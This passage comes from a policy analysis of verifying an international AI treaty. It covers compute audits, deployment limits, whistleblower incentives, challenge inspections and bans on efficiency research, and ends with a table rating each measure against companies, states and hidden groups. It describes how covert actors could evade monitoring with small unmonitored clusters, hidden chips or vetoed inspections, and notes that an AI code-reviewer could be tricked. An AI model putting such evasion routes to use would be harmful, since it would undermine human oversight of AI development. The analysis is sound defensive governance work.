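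The audit is too imprecise to detect a small run inside a large company. Dean and Larsen's error of about 6 per cent, which already assumes extra safeguards against cheating, would amount to 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP a year at a site with 100,000 H100s, enough for about 75 runs of 10^24 FLOP. A company could also do research on chips the auditor can't see, or buy answers from another company's model and use them in its own research, and a group that nobody knows about would not file disclosures at all.

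### Limits on large-scale deployment

Regulators could restrict how widely a company may use a model rather than how it trains one. They would require approval above some number of users or of chips running the model, which cloud companies would help them count. Lifland discusses a related rule, a deployment lag, which makes a company wait before using a new model in its own research. To verify compliance, auditors would have to confirm that none of the company's internal jobs run the restricted model, so they would need the same records of chip use.

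Such limits would work regardless of how the developer trained the model, and they suit harms that require large-scale use, such as the sudden automation of many jobs. They do much less against a model that is dangerous even when only a few people use it because, as Barnett points out, a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a handful.

By a rough calculation, 16 H100s could run about 400 copies of a model with 100 billion active parameters, each writing 20 tokens a second. Such a model needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so the chips would produce about 8,000 tokens a second if they ran at 10 per cent of their rated speed. That is too few copies to serve a popular product, but enough to form a sizeable team of automated hackers or researchers. Preventing such use would require monitoring very small clusters, which is also what makes low training caps so hard to enforce.

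### Whistleblowers, interviews and challenge inspections

People can reveal a project that leaves no trace in satellite images or electricity records. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence work are probably the best ways to find covert projects. Scher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model for rewards. It gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For people in authoritarian countries, asylum for their whole family may matter more than money. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can already do with staff at chemical plants.

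Detection that relies on insiders reporting violations depends on how many people know about a project. DeepSeek listed 199 authors for its V3 model. If each of them independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 86 per cent. For a group of five, it would be 5 per cent. Training that needs less compute therefore weakens this kind of detection only if it also lets smaller teams succeed. It may do so, since a run on 80 chips needs far fewer engineers than one on 80,000.

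A credible tip is of little use unless inspectors can act on it. Under Scher and Abecassis's draft, a country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, and inspectors could make up to 20 such visits a year in each country. But the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would have to approve each visit by consensus. The draft makes no exception for the country under suspicion, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own site. No single country can veto the equivalent inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no country has ever requested one.

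### Restricting the research itself

The most direct response to falling compute needs is to stop the research that lowers them. Scher and colleagues make this one of the two main parts of their proposed agreement, along with controlling chips. They argue that if the parties limited only chips, better algorithms would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous.

They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Those enforcing a treaty might get little warning of a similar discovery. They think more such discoveries are possible, partly because people learn from much less data than current models do.

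Their draft restricts four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- methods for training outside monitored facilities or for evading the compute thresholds;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A technical body would sort projects into prohibited research and controlled research, and the controlled research could continue under monitoring. Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. Each country would set up an agency to stay in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields, penalise violations, and provide a secure way to report accidental forbidden discoveries.

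Verification would cover people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials would interview these researchers, track changes in their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors would also review the code of permitted training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which could use only approved methods. A hidden project could still discover a better method on its few chips, but applying that method on a large monitored cluster would expose the project.

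### How much compute researchers need

If new methods required large experiments, a cap on compute would slow research without banning any ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this with 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett used the original publication to estimate the total FLOP of the experiments and the speed of the hardware.

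About half of the innovations could have been developed with no more than the compute used to train GPT-2, around 10^21 FLOP. About half could also have been developed on no more than 8 H100s, while Scher and colleagues would start monitoring clusters at 16. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed could perform in 28 hours. Nine innovations needed almost no training because they performed the same calculation more efficiently, though some needed a lot of hardware to test. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

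The study may underestimate the compute needed to discover new methods. It counts published experiments but leaves out failed attempts, earlier work that an innovation built on, and later tests at larger scale. Many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so a hidden group with 8 H100s might find a promising method but be unable to tell whether it works at scale. The study also covers only pre-training.

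The total compute used to develop an innovation has also risen, by 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed a measurable amount of training. If that continued, the median innovation of 2028 would need about 10^24 FLOP, and a cap could then slow research considerably. But researchers ran these experiments while compute was plentiful. Under a cap, they would probably run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier, and look for methods that help small runs, the methods that pose the greatest threat to a treaty. Experiments on sample efficiency can already be small, since Kim and colleagues' best ensemble took only about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP.

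### Objections to research restrictions

Enforcement is the most obvious problem, because researchers can develop ideas without a dedicated facility and run a few experiments on very little hardware. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of 8 H100s. A government could also refuse to let foreign inspectors into its military laboratories, whether or not it was hiding anything there.

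Supporters reply that a ban can work without catching everyone. Most researchers want a legal job, investors would withdraw, and a government that recruited many of the best people for a secret programme would probably attract notice. Scher guesses informally that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If it fell to 10 per cent and progress slowed in proportion, the hidden project in the earlier example would need 47 years, rather than 4.7, to bring a dangerous training run down to 10^24 FLOP. The true delay would probably be much shorter, since the people who carried on might include a well-funded state team working on the most promising ideas.

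Automation weakens the case further. Interviews and whistleblowers matter because research needs skilled people. Once AI systems can do the research, a hidden project needs only chips and a capable model. Scher suggests preventing the development of such models, for instance by limiting code to 5 per cent of the training data. That might have been easier a few years ago, because existing models already write code and run experiments. The tests described earlier suggest, however, that they are not yet good at inventing new learning methods.

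The free-inquiry objection to restricting research is strongest for sample efficiency. A hospital with 200 scans of a rare disease needs a method that learns from few examples, and the same method might make general-purpose AI cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues would protect medical applications, but the useful discovery here is the general method. Scher admits that the later effects of research are hard to predict. Restricting publication also raises a legal question in the United States, where the government may classify nuclear weapons information that private citizens produce. In 1979 it tried to stop a publication from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb but dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such a ban violates free speech.

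Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea" but defend this one as necessary to prevent a catastrophe. They cite precedents for restraint, such as the biologists who agreed in 1975 not to perform certain experiments with recombinant DNA. But those biologists adopted their own limits voluntarily. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state with the power to interview researchers and read their code could use it against political opponents. They reply that uncontrolled development could give far more power to the few people who controlled a superintelligence. Whether that justifies the restrictions depends on how likely one thinks such a system is.

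Inspectors who read research code could leak commercial or military secrets. Scher proposes having an AI system review the code and report only violations, but inspectors would then have to confirm that it had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it. A ban on publication would also remove much of the evidence that outsiders use to estimate how fast compute needs are falling. Treaty officials would still see research submitted for review, but independent researchers could no longer check whether the cap was set at the right level.

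### The measures compared

The table applies these measures to a forbidden training run of about 10^24 FLOP, which 80 H100s could complete in a year. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above and on the assumptions that the state has joined a treaty and is cheating on it, and that the authorities do not know about the small group.

| Measure | Known company | State party | Undeclared small group |
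|---|---|---|---|
| Lower or efficiency-adjusted threshold | Works if the company reports honestly | Depends on finding hidden chips | Fails |
| Rules based on company size | Identify whom to inspect | Do not apply | Fail |
| Capability tests | Work for models it submits | Fail for secret models | Fail unless it releases the model |
| Audited compute disclosure | Catches large diversions, misses this run | Covers declared sites only | Fails |
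| Limits on large-scale deployment | Work for public products | Partly work | Catch mass use only |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Work | Partly work, if informants can leave safely | Rarely work, since few people know |
| Challenge inspections | Work after a tip | Partly work, but the state may block them | Work after a tip |
| Research restrictions | Mostly work | Slow a secret programme but may not stop it | Deter many groups, detect few |
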